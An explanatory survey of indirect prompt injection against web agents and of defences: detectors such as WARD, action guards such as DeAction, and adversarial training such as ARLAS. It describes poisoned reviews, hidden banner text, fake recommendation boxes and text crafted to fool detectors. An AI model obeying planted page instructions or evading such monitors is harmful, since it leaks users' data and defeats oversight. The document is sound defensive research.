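# Web-agent defences on real websites and against unseen attackers

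## How web agents are attacked through pages, and what it means for a defence to generalise

A web agent is an AI model that carries out a user's task on the web by reading pages, clicking, typing and navigating. OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use version of Claude were early commercial examples. Strangers, such as sellers, advertisers, reviewers and forum users, write most of what these agents read. Any of them can plant an instruction in a page to try to make an agent drop the user's task or do something extra. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and they call the planted instruction an *injection*. Greshake and colleagues first demonstrated the technique in 2023, against applications built on language models.

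Developers usually test a defence on copies of websites, against attacks written in advance. A defence generalises if it also works on sites and against attackers that played no part in its development. Whether it generalises depends on how the attack reaches the agent and on what the tests measure.

### One shopping task, step by step

One request in *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), written for agents working in a copy of an online shop, is "Show me the ergonomic chair with the best rating". Before the model does anything, the software around it assembles an observation. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical observation, which contains the user's request or the chat so far, a list of open tabs, and the current page.

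A web agent receives a page in one or more of three forms. HTML is the page's complete code, which can exceed a million tokens (the word fragments a model reads). The accessibility tree is a more compact outline that gives each element's role, text and state, though it can still exceed 100,000 tokens. A screenshot shows the page as a person would see it.

The model then picks a single action. *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2025) writes this choice as $a_t = \pi(s_t, T, A_t)$, where $s_t$ is the current observation of the page, $T$ is the user's task, and $A_t$ is the list of actions so far. The *policy*, $\pi$, is the agent's learned rule for choosing its next action, and is stored in the model's weights. In the chair example, the first action might be to type two words into the search box. The browser carries it out, the shop returns a page of results, and the loop starts again with a new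 $s_t$.

A few steps later the agent opens a chair's page to check its rating, and one of the reviews contains an injection. *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) can simulate this kind of poisoned review, as well as banner and pop-up advertisements that the attacker has paid for. The formula keeps the review (part of $s_t$) apart from the request ($T$), but the model receives both in one input. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that language models have no formal way of telling instructions from data. The model has to work out which sentences to obey from context that the attacker has partly written.

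An injection can reach an agent only if it appears in the form of the page that the agent reads. The paid banners in DoomArena carried their text in parts of the code that a human shopper never sees, so an agent reading the accessibility tree received it, but one reading only screenshots would not have. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) instead displayed its injections on the screen, where agents that read screenshots would see them.

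An agent can't defend itself by ignoring the page, because the page also holds the values and controls that the task requires, as Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) explain in *AdvSim2Real*. Examples are a chair's rating and the button that sorts the results. Plenty of legitimate page text is also phrased as an instruction, such as a note telling shoppers to choose a colour before checkout.

A badly chosen task can hide this difficulty. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) planted injections in the descriptions of software issues and asked agents to post a fixed comment on the issue. An agent could do that without reading the description, so a defence that blanked it out would not have hurt performance on the task. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaces the task with one in which the right comment depends on what the description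 mentions.

### What the attacker controls

A threat model defines who the attacker is and what they can control. In the attacks considered here, the user is honest, and the attacker controls some of the page's content but cannot alter the user's request or the agent's weights. Researchers disagree about how much of the content to assume the attacker controls.

Evtimov and colleagues assume an attacker with little control over the site, who can post issues and comments but cannot change the layout, create pop-ups or edit what other people wrote. The attacker in VPI-Bench can also work without breaking into a site, using only a shop page, an advertisement or a message that the agent will come across. Liao and colleagues assume a much more powerful attacker, either a dishonest site developer or someone who has contaminated a code library that an honest developer uses. Evtimov and colleagues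 object to threat models of this kind because somebody who controls the form fields on a checkout page can already collect card numbers from every visitor and has no need to hijack an agent. Their objection is right about card numbers but weaker when the agent carries something no form would ask for, such as the full text of the user's request, which was one of the two things Liao and colleagues tried to extract.

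Attackers also want different things. The goals in WASP include deleting a project, changing an account's email address and posting abuse. Hashmi and colleagues model the attacker as a page author who only wants the user's task to fail.

### What the tests count

Three measures recur. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves the stated goal. *Clean completion* is the share of user tasks that the agent finishes when nobody is attacking, and *attacked completion* is the share it finishes under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues call the last two benign utility and utility under attack, but they count a run towards utility under attack only if the agent finishes the task and the attack leaves no side effects.

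It is tempting to treat attack success and attacked completion as mirror images. But an attacked run can end in four ways: only the attacker gets what they wanted, only the user does, both do, or neither does. Attack success counts the runs where the attacker wins, including those where both win, and attacked completion does the same for the user. Adding them gives

attack success + attacked completion = 100% + both − neither

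so each can move without the other whenever "both" or "neither" changes.

Boisvert and colleagues tested an agent running GPT-4o on a copy of Reddit, where paid banners hijacked it in 80.7% of runs. The agent finished the user's task in 11.4% of runs. The attack and the task never both succeeded in the same run, and in about 8% of runs neither did. They then added a second model as a judge that aborted the run when it detected an attack. Attack success fell to zero, but so did task completion under attack, because every attacked run was aborted. Task completion without an attack fell only from 21.2% to 18.6%, within the margin of error, so a report giving only that measure and attack success would have made the defence look nearly perfect. Aborting may well be the right outcome if the attacker is a thief, but it gives a page author who wants the task to fail exactly that result.

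An attack is harder to notice when the agent does what the attacker wants and also completes the user's task. Liao and colleagues designed their attack so that the agent would leak personal data and then continue with the user's task, such as buying a gift card. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, the leak succeeded at 70% of the action steps tested. Hashmi and colleagues state that they measure only task completion, so their results cannot reveal leaks that leave the task unaffected.

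More recent figures show both measures worsening under attack, though by different amounts. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on nine synthetic websites against an attacker that learned from earlier runs. The attacker reached its goal in 20.4% of runs, while task completion fell from 61.9% without attacks to 44.4% with them. By the sum above, at least 35% of the attacked runs achieved neither the user's task nor the attacker's goal. Much of that must be ordinary failure, since the agents already failed 38% of the tasks without attacks.

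An agent can also avoid doing harm because it fails to finish the attacker's task. Evtimov and colleagues therefore separate partial hijacking, in which the agent is diverted from the user's task, from full hijacking, in which it achieves the attacker's goal. Among the models of early 2025, agents began to follow the injection in 16% to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in at most 17%. GPT-4o-mini in one configuration was diverted in 54% of runs and never completed an attacker's goal, but it completed only 30% of the users' goals. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence", and it is unreliable because it weakens as agents improve. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, divide an attack into three stages: the agent lands on the attacker's page, interacts with it, and completes the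 harmful action.

Defences that raise alarms need two more measures. *Recall* is the share of malicious pages that a detector flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless pages or actions that it flags. Even a low false alarm rate can interrupt many tasks, because each task passes through many pages. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless pages, independently of one another, and stops the agent each time. It would interrupt about 45% of safe runs that are thirty pages long.

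### Four ways for an attack to be new

An *unseen* attack is one that was not used to build or train the defence. It can be new in at least four ways.

A defence may face sites it was not trained on. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on pages from 709 web addresses and 10 simulated platforms, then tested it on 50 other addresses and 6 other platforms. This properly tests the detector on unfamiliar sites, but the same process generated the attacks for both sets, so a high score may not carry over to other kinds of attack. The site itself also affects how often an attack succeeds. In DoomArena, the pop-up attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 88.5% of runs on the Reddit copy and 42.7% on the shopping copy.

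The injection may also appear in a new place or form. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested agents that call software tools by moving the same text from a tool's output to the tool's description. Attack success rose from 8.8% to 74.6% against Gemini-3-Flash, but fell from 54.9% to 6.8% against GPT-4.1. Of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 models, 35 changed order in the safety ranking. Most models changed less than those two. For the median model, testing only tool outputs understated the higher of the two risks by 1.4 percentage points. These agents did not browse, but web pages also have more than one place for an injection, since they contain both hidden code and a visible image. A detector that reads only text will miss an injection that exists only in the image, even if it has passed tests on many new sites.

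New wording can matter even when the site and where the injection appears stay the same. Even with a warning in its instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was diverted in 50% of WASP runs when the injection referred to the user's task, and in 32% when it was generic. A new strategy is a bigger change than new wording. Zhang and colleagues observe that earlier tests of on-screen injections stated the malicious goal openly. Their own pages show an ordinary-looking site notice with a button that leads somewhere harmful. The screenshot doesn't show where the button leads, so a detector that has learned to look for suspicious commands may find none.

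Finally, the attacker may adapt. A *fixed attack* is written in advance, without reference to the defence under test. An *adaptive attacker* knows how the defence works or learns from its responses. The adaptive attacker used by Zhang and colleagues knows what the defence takes in and how it decides, but has no access to its weights. The attacker in ANGLER learns only from the outcomes of earlier runs, and even this weaker adaptation raised attack success from 15.2% to 20.4%.

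A good score on fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an adaptive attacker, because the score is an average and the attacker searches for the attacks that get through. Even without learning from failed attempts, an attacker whose attempts each had an independent 5% chance of success would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Debenedetti and colleagues argue more generally that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack but is still not robust.

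Testing a defence against an adaptive attacker does not cover the other three. However well the attacker adapts on the few sites where the defence was trained, the result is weak evidence about other sites. An adaptive attacker may also be one that the defence already met in training. Hashmi and colleagues test their agent against attackers that had learned from it during its training, and separately against Kimi-K3, which is the only unseen attacker of these because it took no part in that training.

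### The test beds

Seven test beds recur in this research. The oldest is MiniWoB++, from *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018). It predates the problem of attacks through pages and tests whether an agent can operate a page at all. In the table, "toy" pages are small and artificial, "copied" pages belong to sites that researchers rebuilt for testing, and "recorded" pages were saved from real sites.

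| Test bed | Source | Pages | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB++ | Liu and colleagues | Toy | Exercises on a page of 160 by 210 pixels, such as ticking the named boxes |
| WebArena | Zhou and colleagues | Copied | A working shop, forum, code-hosting site and shop back office, with data from real sites; 812 tasks |
| BrowserGym | Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues | None of its own | A common interface for running agents on MiniWoB++, WebArena and others |
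| AgentDojo | Debenedetti and colleagues | Toy | Simulated email, chat, travel and banking apps, reached by tool calls instead of a browser; 97 tasks, 629 attack cases |
| WASP | Evtimov and colleagues | Copied | Working versions of GitLab and Reddit; 21 attacker goals |
| EIA | Liao and colleagues | Recorded | 177 single steps involving personal data, on saved pages from real sites |
| VPI-Bench | Cao and colleagues | Copied | 306 cases on rebuilt Amazon, Booking, BBC, Messenger and email pages |

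None of the seven places injections on a live site on the public web. A planted attack could harm real users, and live pages change from week to week, which makes results hard to compare. Success on the pages they do use therefore has to be checked against other evidence, including injections found on the public web and studies that compare many detectors at once. *WAInjectBench* (2025) was the first such study for web agents.

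### Where a defence can sit

There are three ways to try to stop a planted review from causing a wrong click. The first is to use a *detector*, also called a guard model, which is a separate model or filter that inspects pages or proposed actions and raises an alarm. Cao, Chen and colleagues built one that reads the user's task, the HTML and the screenshot while the agent works. The second is to train the agent itself so that injections no longer divert it. Hashmi and colleagues do this by *co-training*, in which an attacker model and the agent learn against each other. They train inside a *world model*, which stands in for a website by predicting the next page. The third is *confinement*, which limits what page content the agent sees and which actions it may take, whatever the content says. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* limits what the agent sees.

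In the chair example, a detector would flag the page with the planted review. A resistant agent would read the review and keep comparing ratings. A confined agent might never receive the review's text, or might receive it but have no permission to act outside the shop.

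## The case for a separate detector trained on many attacks

An agent shopping for a chair has to use the information on a page while also deciding which parts of the page to distrust. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *WebAgentGuard* that a single model does this badly because its reasoning is geared to finishing the task, so it puts following instructions ahead of checking them. They assign the checking to a second model that doesn't also have to complete the task.

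Much of the appeal of a separate detector is practical. Developers can add one without changing the agent or the model behind it, which is why Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, calls detectors the easiest defence to adopt. One detector can protect agents built by several companies, including agents whose weights are secret. Cao and colleagues, who built the WARD detector, see a risk that safety training the agent itself will make it less skilled. A separate detector avoids this risk because the agent isn't retrained.

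A detector is also quick to update. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that watches the agent's screen and pauses the run when it suspects an injection. After testers discovered new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day, measured on 77 attempts by its own red-team testers. This shows that a developer can close a known gap quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that the monitor would catch attacks the testers never thought of. The monitor wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.3%.

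### Running alongside the agent

Chen and colleagues send each page, as text and as a screenshot, to the agent and the detector at the same time. While the agent generates its next action $a_t$, the detector produces a verdict $g_t$, which is 1 to allow the action and 0 to refuse it. A gateway holds the action until the verdict arrives. If the verdict is 0, the gateway prompts the user, who can approve the action ($h_t = 1$). The action goes ahead if either $g_t$ or $h_t$ equals 1. The detector can't suggest a better action, so the run ends if the user also refuses.

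This design adds no delay as long as the detector finishes before the agent does. Chen and colleagues timed the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of their detector at 2.2 and 3.2 seconds per page, against 5.4 to 7.7 seconds for the agents. Cao and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same people, later timed both versions at about 9.6 seconds on pages from VPI-Bench, which is slower than any of the agents. The agents' times are identical in the two papers, so the difference presumably comes from how each team ran the detector. WARD, a smaller model that generates about a third as much text before classifying a page, took about 2.4 seconds on the same pages.

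The user can override the detector so that a false alarm doesn't stop a task. On WebArena's shopping and map tasks, the larger WebAgentGuard reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. Chen and colleagues recovered part of that loss by modelling a user who clears a flagged page once, but they assumed the user always knows the page is harmless, and a real user would often have to guess.

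### Checking the page or checking the action

WebAgentGuard inspects what the agent reads. Zhang and colleagues call such systems content-level detectors, as distinct from action-level guards, which check what the agent is about to do. In the chair example, a content-level detector looks for an injection in the reviews, while an action-level guard checks whether the agent's proposed click helps to find a chair.

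*SnapGuard*, by Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), is a content-level detector designed to use as little computation as possible. It reads only the screenshot and needs no graphics processor. It measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the image, because its developers found that injected pages tend to look unusually smooth. It also extracts the visible text, including text too faint for most people to notice, and looks for phrases that push the reader to act, such as requests for passwords. The check takes 1.8 seconds, compared with 14.5 seconds for GPT-4o prompted to do the same job.

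The savings come with a large loss of accuracy. Across eight kinds of attack, SnapGuard's average recall was 66%, ranging from 82% on some VPI-Bench pages to 13% on an attack that subtly alters the screenshot. It also flagged 14% of harmless screenshots. If those false alarms were independent, it would interrupt about 99% of safe thirty-page runs.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents DeAction, a guard that checks each action the agent proposes. An action passes if it serves the user's request and not some other instruction, has no unauthorised consequences, and can reasonably count as a step towards finishing the task. It can pass even if it is clumsy or turns out to be useless. A quick check approves the obvious cases. For the rest, a language model looks for injections on the screen, works out what the action does, predicts its consequences, and compares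 them with the user's request. If the action fails, DeAction sends its reasons to the agent, which can try again up to three times.

Ning and colleagues ran three agents with and without DeAction. They took the attacks from RedTeamCUA, a test bed that combines websites with desktop software, and the attack-free tasks from OSWorld, a set of ordinary computer tasks.

| Agent | Attack success, without → with DeAction | Attacked completion | Clean completion |
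|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 44% → 76% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% → 4% | 82% → 84% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 48% → 60% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

DeAction lets the agent try again after a flagged step, whereas the judge that Boisvert and colleagues tried aborted every attacked run. DeAction flagged 16% of steps, and the agent eventually corrected 78% of those and carried on. The percentages for attacked runs are all even numbers, which suggests only about fifty tasks per agent, so small differences such as 82% against 84% mean little.

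Action-level guards slow the agent down, because they can't start until it has chosen an action. DeAction accounted for 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds in an average step. It also sees the same screen as the agent, and Ning and colleagues found that well-disguised instructions sometimes fooled it too.

Google's Chrome browser avoids that second problem by limiting the input to its action-level guard. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a critic that receives only a summary of the proposed action and none of the page's untrusted text, so an injection can't reach it directly. But this also leaves the critic with less context to judge by. Chrome also runs a content-level detector in parallel with the agent, and Parker concedes that the detector can't flag everything. He gives no recall or false alarm rate for the critic or the detector.

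### How Cao and colleagues trained WARD

The obvious remedy for content-level detectors that miss attacks is to train them on more kinds of attack. Cao and colleagues blame the weakness of earlier detectors largely on narrow training. WebAgentGuard was trained on 5,375 pages written by GPT-5. Its developers took the injections from a public collection of general-purpose instructions and inserted them at random positions. BrowseSafe, a detector from 2025, was trained on 14,700 samples of HTML and no screenshots. WARD's main training set has 177,585 samples from 709 web addresses and 10 replica platforms.

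Cao and colleagues collected pages from the most visited sites in 21 categories, which gave them 808 usable addresses. They wrote five harmless tasks for each address and let a browsing agent attempt them for up to 100 steps, saving the HTML and a screenshot at every step. Injections can also arrive in emails, chats and posts, so the team built 20 replicas of email, messaging, shopping, social media and collaboration platforms. They divided the sites into three non-overlapping groups for the main training, later rounds against an adaptive attacker, and testing.

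Next they inserted text into the saved pages. On a real site it might appear as a pop-up, a banner or a footer, and on a replica as a message, a comment or a product description. Each page got a harmful and a harmless insertion, both written by the same language model for the same place. The harmful text was meant to serve an attacker's goal, such as extracting personal data, triggering an unauthorised action or making the agent worse at its task. The harmless text had no such goal. Without these pairs, a detector could do well in training by flagging every pop-up. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a newer benchmark for detectors, also matches each attacked page with a harmless control.

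The injected text could be in the HTML, the screenshot or both, and each sample's label records which. Cao and colleagues then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write an explanation for each sample, giving it hints when it got the verdict or the location wrong. They used the results to train two small open models, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, to output an explanation, the attacker's goal, the location of the injection and a verdict.

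A detector reads the same page as the agent, so an attacker can also plant text meant for the detector, such as a false assurance that the page is safe. After its main training, the smaller WARD model flagged every EIA page, but only 35% of them once Cao and colleagues added such text to the HTML. They then trained it further on 10,500 harmful samples that targeted the detector and 10,500 harmless ones, and its recall returned to 100%, even though the test wording was not in its training data. The same kind of attack cut the larger WebAgentGuard model's recall on EIA from 85% to 27%. Chen and colleagues had earlier tried one fixed instruction aimed at their detector and found that it did little or no damage, but resisting a single fixed attack is weak evidence that a detector will resist others.

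The last stage pits an attacker model against the detector on sites reserved for this stage. The attacker writes an injection for a page, using the detector's explanations and a record of what worked and what failed on that page and elsewhere on the site. A third model, the validator, rejects injections too weak to redirect an agent, so the attacker can't succeed by writing something harmless. Once ten injections per site have passed the validator and evaded the detector, the detector trains on them. The process then repeats against the improved detector, for three cycles in all.

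In this stage WARD learns by reinforcement. It gives six answers for each page, and training strengthens the ones that earn more than the group's average. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict and the location are both right} \\ 0.5 & \text{if only the verdict is right} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A detector gets half credit if it correctly labels a page as harmful but misidentifies where the injection is. This scoring rewards finding the injection over guessing from the general look of the page.

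Cao and colleagues found that these rounds helped on sites that were new to WARD, where the attacker had ten attempts per page instead of the five allowed in training. The share of pages on which the attacker got past WARD fell from 28.8% before the rounds to 5.6% afterwards for the smaller version, and from 21.9% to 3.1% for the larger one. But this was the same attacker, running on the same model, that WARD had trained against. A second test used an attack method from another research group, PIArena, driven by GPT-5.1, which succeeded in only about 3% of 1,700 cases. WARD had not seen that attacker before, but the test used tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents, with no web pages involved.

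### WARD's results against earlier detectors

Cao and colleagues then ran WARD and 25 other systems on four outside benchmarks: EIA, VPI-Bench, WASP and a set of pop-up attacks placed on 50 popular sites. Both sizes of WARD flagged every harmful page. The table gives recall for some of the systems.

| System | Pop-ups | EIA | VPI-Bench | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 0% | 94.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
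| WebAgentGuard, 4 billion parameters | 37.6% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| WebAgentGuard, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 84.7% | 78.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4, no special training | 99.6% | 100% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no special training | 99.7% | 100% | 95.4% | 100% |
| WARD, both sizes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Some of these gaps come from differences in the detectors' inputs. BrowseSafe scored zero on the pop-up attacks because it reads only HTML and those attacks exist only in the screenshot. WebAgentGuard reads both, so its misses must have another cause. The larger version had caught 98% of harmful pages made in the same way as its training pages, but here it caught between 58% and 85%. The smaller version did better than the larger one on two benchmarks and far worse on pop-ups. Chen and colleagues had measured higher recall for the larger version on the three benchmarks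 they tried (90% on pop-ups, 94% on EIA and 88% on VPI-Bench), but those figures are also below 98%.

Liu found a more extreme version of this pattern in detectors that screen the output of software tools. With its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, a detector called PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data had included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Liu concludes that a detector's benchmark score mostly measures how closely the test inputs resemble its training inputs. A detector tuned on one collection of attacks may have learned that collection's format and little about injections in general.

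The best evidence that training on a wider range of attacks helps comes from training WARD on only half of its sources. The smaller model caught 99% of the attacks in VPI-Bench but 81% of the pop-ups when it was trained only on the replica platforms, with their messages and posts. When it was trained only on insertions into real sites, it caught every pop-up but 76% of VPI-Bench, which includes emails and chat messages. With both halves, it caught about 99% or more on each. Broader data therefore does help, but in this comparison it did so by supplying the kind of attack that had been missing, which someone had to think of first.

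The perfect scores are less impressive given that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with only a prompt and no special training for this job, both caught nearly everything outside VPI-Bench. Most of these attacks are evidently easy for a strong model to recognise. Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. EIA, VPI-Bench and WASP supplied only harmful pages, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100% on all three. WARD's advantage over the large models is clearer on harmless pages. On Cao and colleagues' own test set, which has equal numbers of harmful and harmless pages, the published accuracy and recall imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged about 17% of the harmless ones and the smaller WARD about 1%.

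WARD's false alarm rate was even lower in ordinary use. Cao and colleagues ran the detectors beside a GPT-4o agent through 802 WebArena tasks (7,605 steps) with no attacks. The larger WARD model flagged 0.25% of steps, or about 19, and the agent completed about two fewer tasks as a result. The larger WebAgentGuard model flagged 13.1% of steps and lowered the completion rate by 7.9 percentage points. These results support the claim that a detector can leave the agent's skill intact, but only if it rarely raises false alarms.

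Cao and colleagues also ran WARD alongside two agents on VPI-Bench, and the attack success rate fell from 34% for one agent and 77% for the other to zero for both. They didn't report how many of the users' tasks the agents completed in those runs.

### What "outside" means here

WARD trained on no pages from the four benchmarks, which differ from its training data in their websites, page designs and wording. But most of the benchmark attacks appear in pop-ups, emails, messages and posts, which WARD also trained on, and VPI-Bench and WARD share a lead author. WASP supplied only 84 harmful pages, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3.5%.

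More importantly, the attacks also resemble the training data in that they tell the agent what to do. Cao and colleagues designed WARD for attacks whose intent is visible in the text or image, and they acknowledge that it may miss attacks made of tiny pixel changes. An ordinary-looking notice with a harmful link behind its button falls between these two types, and such pages defeated WARD when Zhang and colleagues later tested it. The 100% result is good evidence that WARD works on new sites and new phrasing, but the test did not include attacks that hide their purpose.

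One of WARD's own failures shows how hard those can be. On a copy of a page from Kleinanzeigen, a German classifieds site, the user wanted ten used city bikes in Berlin for under €200. The adaptive attacker added what looked like the site's own recommendation box, with ten invented listings already in the format the user had asked for. WARD judged the page harmless, but an agent that trusted the box would have returned ten bikes that didn't exist. Cao and colleagues point out that a stricter detector would probably catch more boxes like this one, but would also flag more of the genuine ones that shops provide to help people.

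## The case for training resistance into the agent itself

The page of invented bike listings contained little that WARD could use to detect an attack. But anyone training the agent on that page could have scored the whole run as a failure, because the user would have got no real bikes. Supporters of training the agent itself build their case on its ability to learn from the results of its own actions, whereas a detector learns from labels on pages.

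### The argument and the main objection

The agent needs the page to do its task, so it has to keep working even when something on the page looks suspicious. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, contrast injections with jailbreaks, where the user makes the harmful request and refusing is often right. Under an injection, the user's request is still legitimate, so an agent that refuses everything fails the user.

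Developers can't list the attacks in advance either. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that the agent in its Atlas browser may encounter planted instructions in emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and any web page it opens. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now look less like blunt commands and more like social engineering, the manipulation fraudsters use on people. OpenAI argues that recognising such an attack from its content is as hard as recognising a lie, and that a filter often lacks the context to do it.

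He et al. describe the weakness of filters more formally. Let $o$ be the text the agent has just retrieved. A content-level detector computes features $\phi(o)$, such as wording or structure, and uses only those features to decide whether to block $o$. Because the attacker writes part of $o$, they can keep rewording an injection until its features fall outside the blocked range, without changing its goal. They can't reword the user's request, so a training signal based on whether the agent carried out that request depends on something the attacker doesn't control.

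Their own tests on AgentDojo support the part about filters. Fixed attacks hijacked an unprotected agent running Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 33.3% of runs on average. PIGuard, one of the detectors Liu examined, cut this to 3.3%. But PIGuard didn't help against six adaptive attack methods on a smaller set of cases, where attack success was 33.8% with it and 32.1% without.

This argument applies only to detectors that judge content alone, because an action-level guard such as DeAction also relies on the user's request. The main advantage of training over such a guard is lower cost, since a trained agent needs no second model to check each step.

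Supporters conclude that a trained policy should depend less on what known attacks look like. The main objection is that the policy still learns from the attacks used in training. An agent can earn full reward by recognising those particular attacks, which would make it a detector built into the agent's weights, with the same blind spots as a separate detector. The usual reply is to train the attacker too. Once the agent resists one trick, an attacker rewarded for success has to find another, so memorising old tricks is no longer enough.

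### Training on fixed injections

Early trained defences did not use an attacker that learns. The instruction hierarchy, proposed by Wallace and colleagues in 2024, trains a model to prioritise instructions from more privileged sources, so the user's request should outrank text on a web page. StruQ (2024) adds a front end that passes the request and the outside data to the model separately, and trains the model to follow only the request. SecAlign, by some of the same researchers, uses preference training, in which the model learns to favour an answer that ignores the injection over one that obeys it.

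In its developers' tests, StruQ was secure against many kinds of hand-written injection but only reduced the success of attacks found by automated optimisation. Hashmi and colleagues note that attackers who optimised against the trained models later got past both StruQ and Meta SecAlign, the released successor to SecAlign. They blame the training data, a fixed mixture of attack templates that programmers wrote in advance.

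### Two models that learn against each other

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed templates with an attacker model. Their system, ARLAS, trains the attacker and the agent against each other on BrowserGym tasks. Both examples they show are MiniWoB++ exercises.

The agent holds made-up details about its user, such as an address and a password, which the attacker tries to make it reveal. At each step the attacker reads the task and a text outline of the page and writes an injection, which the software adds at a random line. The agent then reads the altered page and chooses an action. The software searches the agent's actions for the made-up details. A run lasts at most five steps, and the rewards come only at the end.

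| How the run ends | Attacker's reward | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reveals private details | +1 | −1 |
| The agent completes the task | −1 | +1 |
| The agent fails or runs out of steps | −1 | −1 |

Both sides lose when the task fails, although Wang and colleagues call the setup a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The penalty for failing stops the agent from earning reward by refusing to act. But it is the same as the penalty for leaking, so an agent that can't finish a task gains nothing by failing without a leak. The attacker gets no reward for merely derailing the task.

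Neither model can learn much at first, because both rarely succeed. ARLAS therefore begins with imitation. Larger models from the same families play both roles in 10,000 runs, and ARLAS keeps only the runs in which one side reached its goal. Each smaller model then learns to reproduce the outputs of the larger models that succeeded in its role. A penalty keeps each model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

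Reinforcement learning then takes over. The software runs each task many times and compares every run with the rest of its group. If run $g$ ends with reward $r_g$, its advantage is

$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose a group has eight runs, and the agent earns +1 in six of them and −1 in two. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each successful run then has an advantage of about +0.58, and each failed run about −1.73. Training makes the actions in the successful runs more likely and those in the failed runs less likely, and each failure carries three times the weight of each success. If all eight runs end the same way, every advantage is zero and ARLAS discards the group, because the task was too easy or too hard to teach anything.

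Every action in a run gets the same advantage, so if the agent leaks a password, training penalises a sensible first click in that run as much as the leak. Only comparing many runs separates the good click from the leak. ARLAS uses sixteen runs for each of 128 tasks.

An agent that trains only against the newest attacker may lose its resistance to an older trick. The attacker can then return to that trick, and the two models can end up repeating the same attacks and defences. To prevent this, ARLAS saves a copy of the attacker after every round, and in each run the agent faces a copy drawn at random from those saved so far. The attacker always faces the newest agent, so it can't earn reward with tricks that only worked on a weaker one.

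### What ARLAS achieved

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, for fifteen rounds and tested it on BrowserGym tasks it had not seen. The final attacker extracted private details from the untrained model in 55% of runs and from the trained agent in 37%. The share of runs in which the agent completed its task despite the attack rose from 15% to 33%. A leak ends the run, so no run can include both a leak and a completed task. About 30% of runs had neither, both before and after training. The overall 18-percentage-point drop in leaks was therefore matched by an equal rise in completed tasks, not by the agent giving up more often.

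Task completion without an attack also rose, from 38% to 56%, but not because of training against an attacker, since a version trained only to complete tasks reached 59%. That version remained easy to attack, revealing private details to the final ARLAS attacker in 48% of runs.

In the same comparison, the full ARLAS agent leaked in 34% of runs. A version trained only against the newest attacker leaked in 41%. An agent trained with another method, in which the attacker improves its injections by trial and error without updating its weights, leaked in 39%. The comparison favours ARLAS because the test attacker came from its own training. Against attackers from two rival training methods, the ARLAS agent leaked in 6% of runs, but these attackers were weak and fooled even the untrained model only 9% and 11% of the time.

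The attacker was also still improving faster than the agent when training stopped. When Wang and colleagues paired agents and attackers from the same stage, attack success rose from 22% after the imitation stage to 37% after fifteen rounds, even though the agent had become harder for any particular attacker to fool.

On AgentDojo, where the tasks and attacks were both new, attack success fell only from 6.3% to 5.4%, and task completion rose from 24.4% to 25.8%. For Qwen3 14B, the other trained model, attack success fell from 1.6% to 1.4%. Such low starting rates leave little room for improvement, so the results are weak evidence either way about how well the training transfers.

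### Attacks that appear in the screenshot too

ARLAS agents never see the page as an image. *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (DMAST; Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to agents that read screenshots as well as text. In DMAST, the attacker writes HTML and styling that the browser adds to the page. The screenshot and the accessibility tree both come from that altered page, so they match, and comparing them won't reveal the attack.

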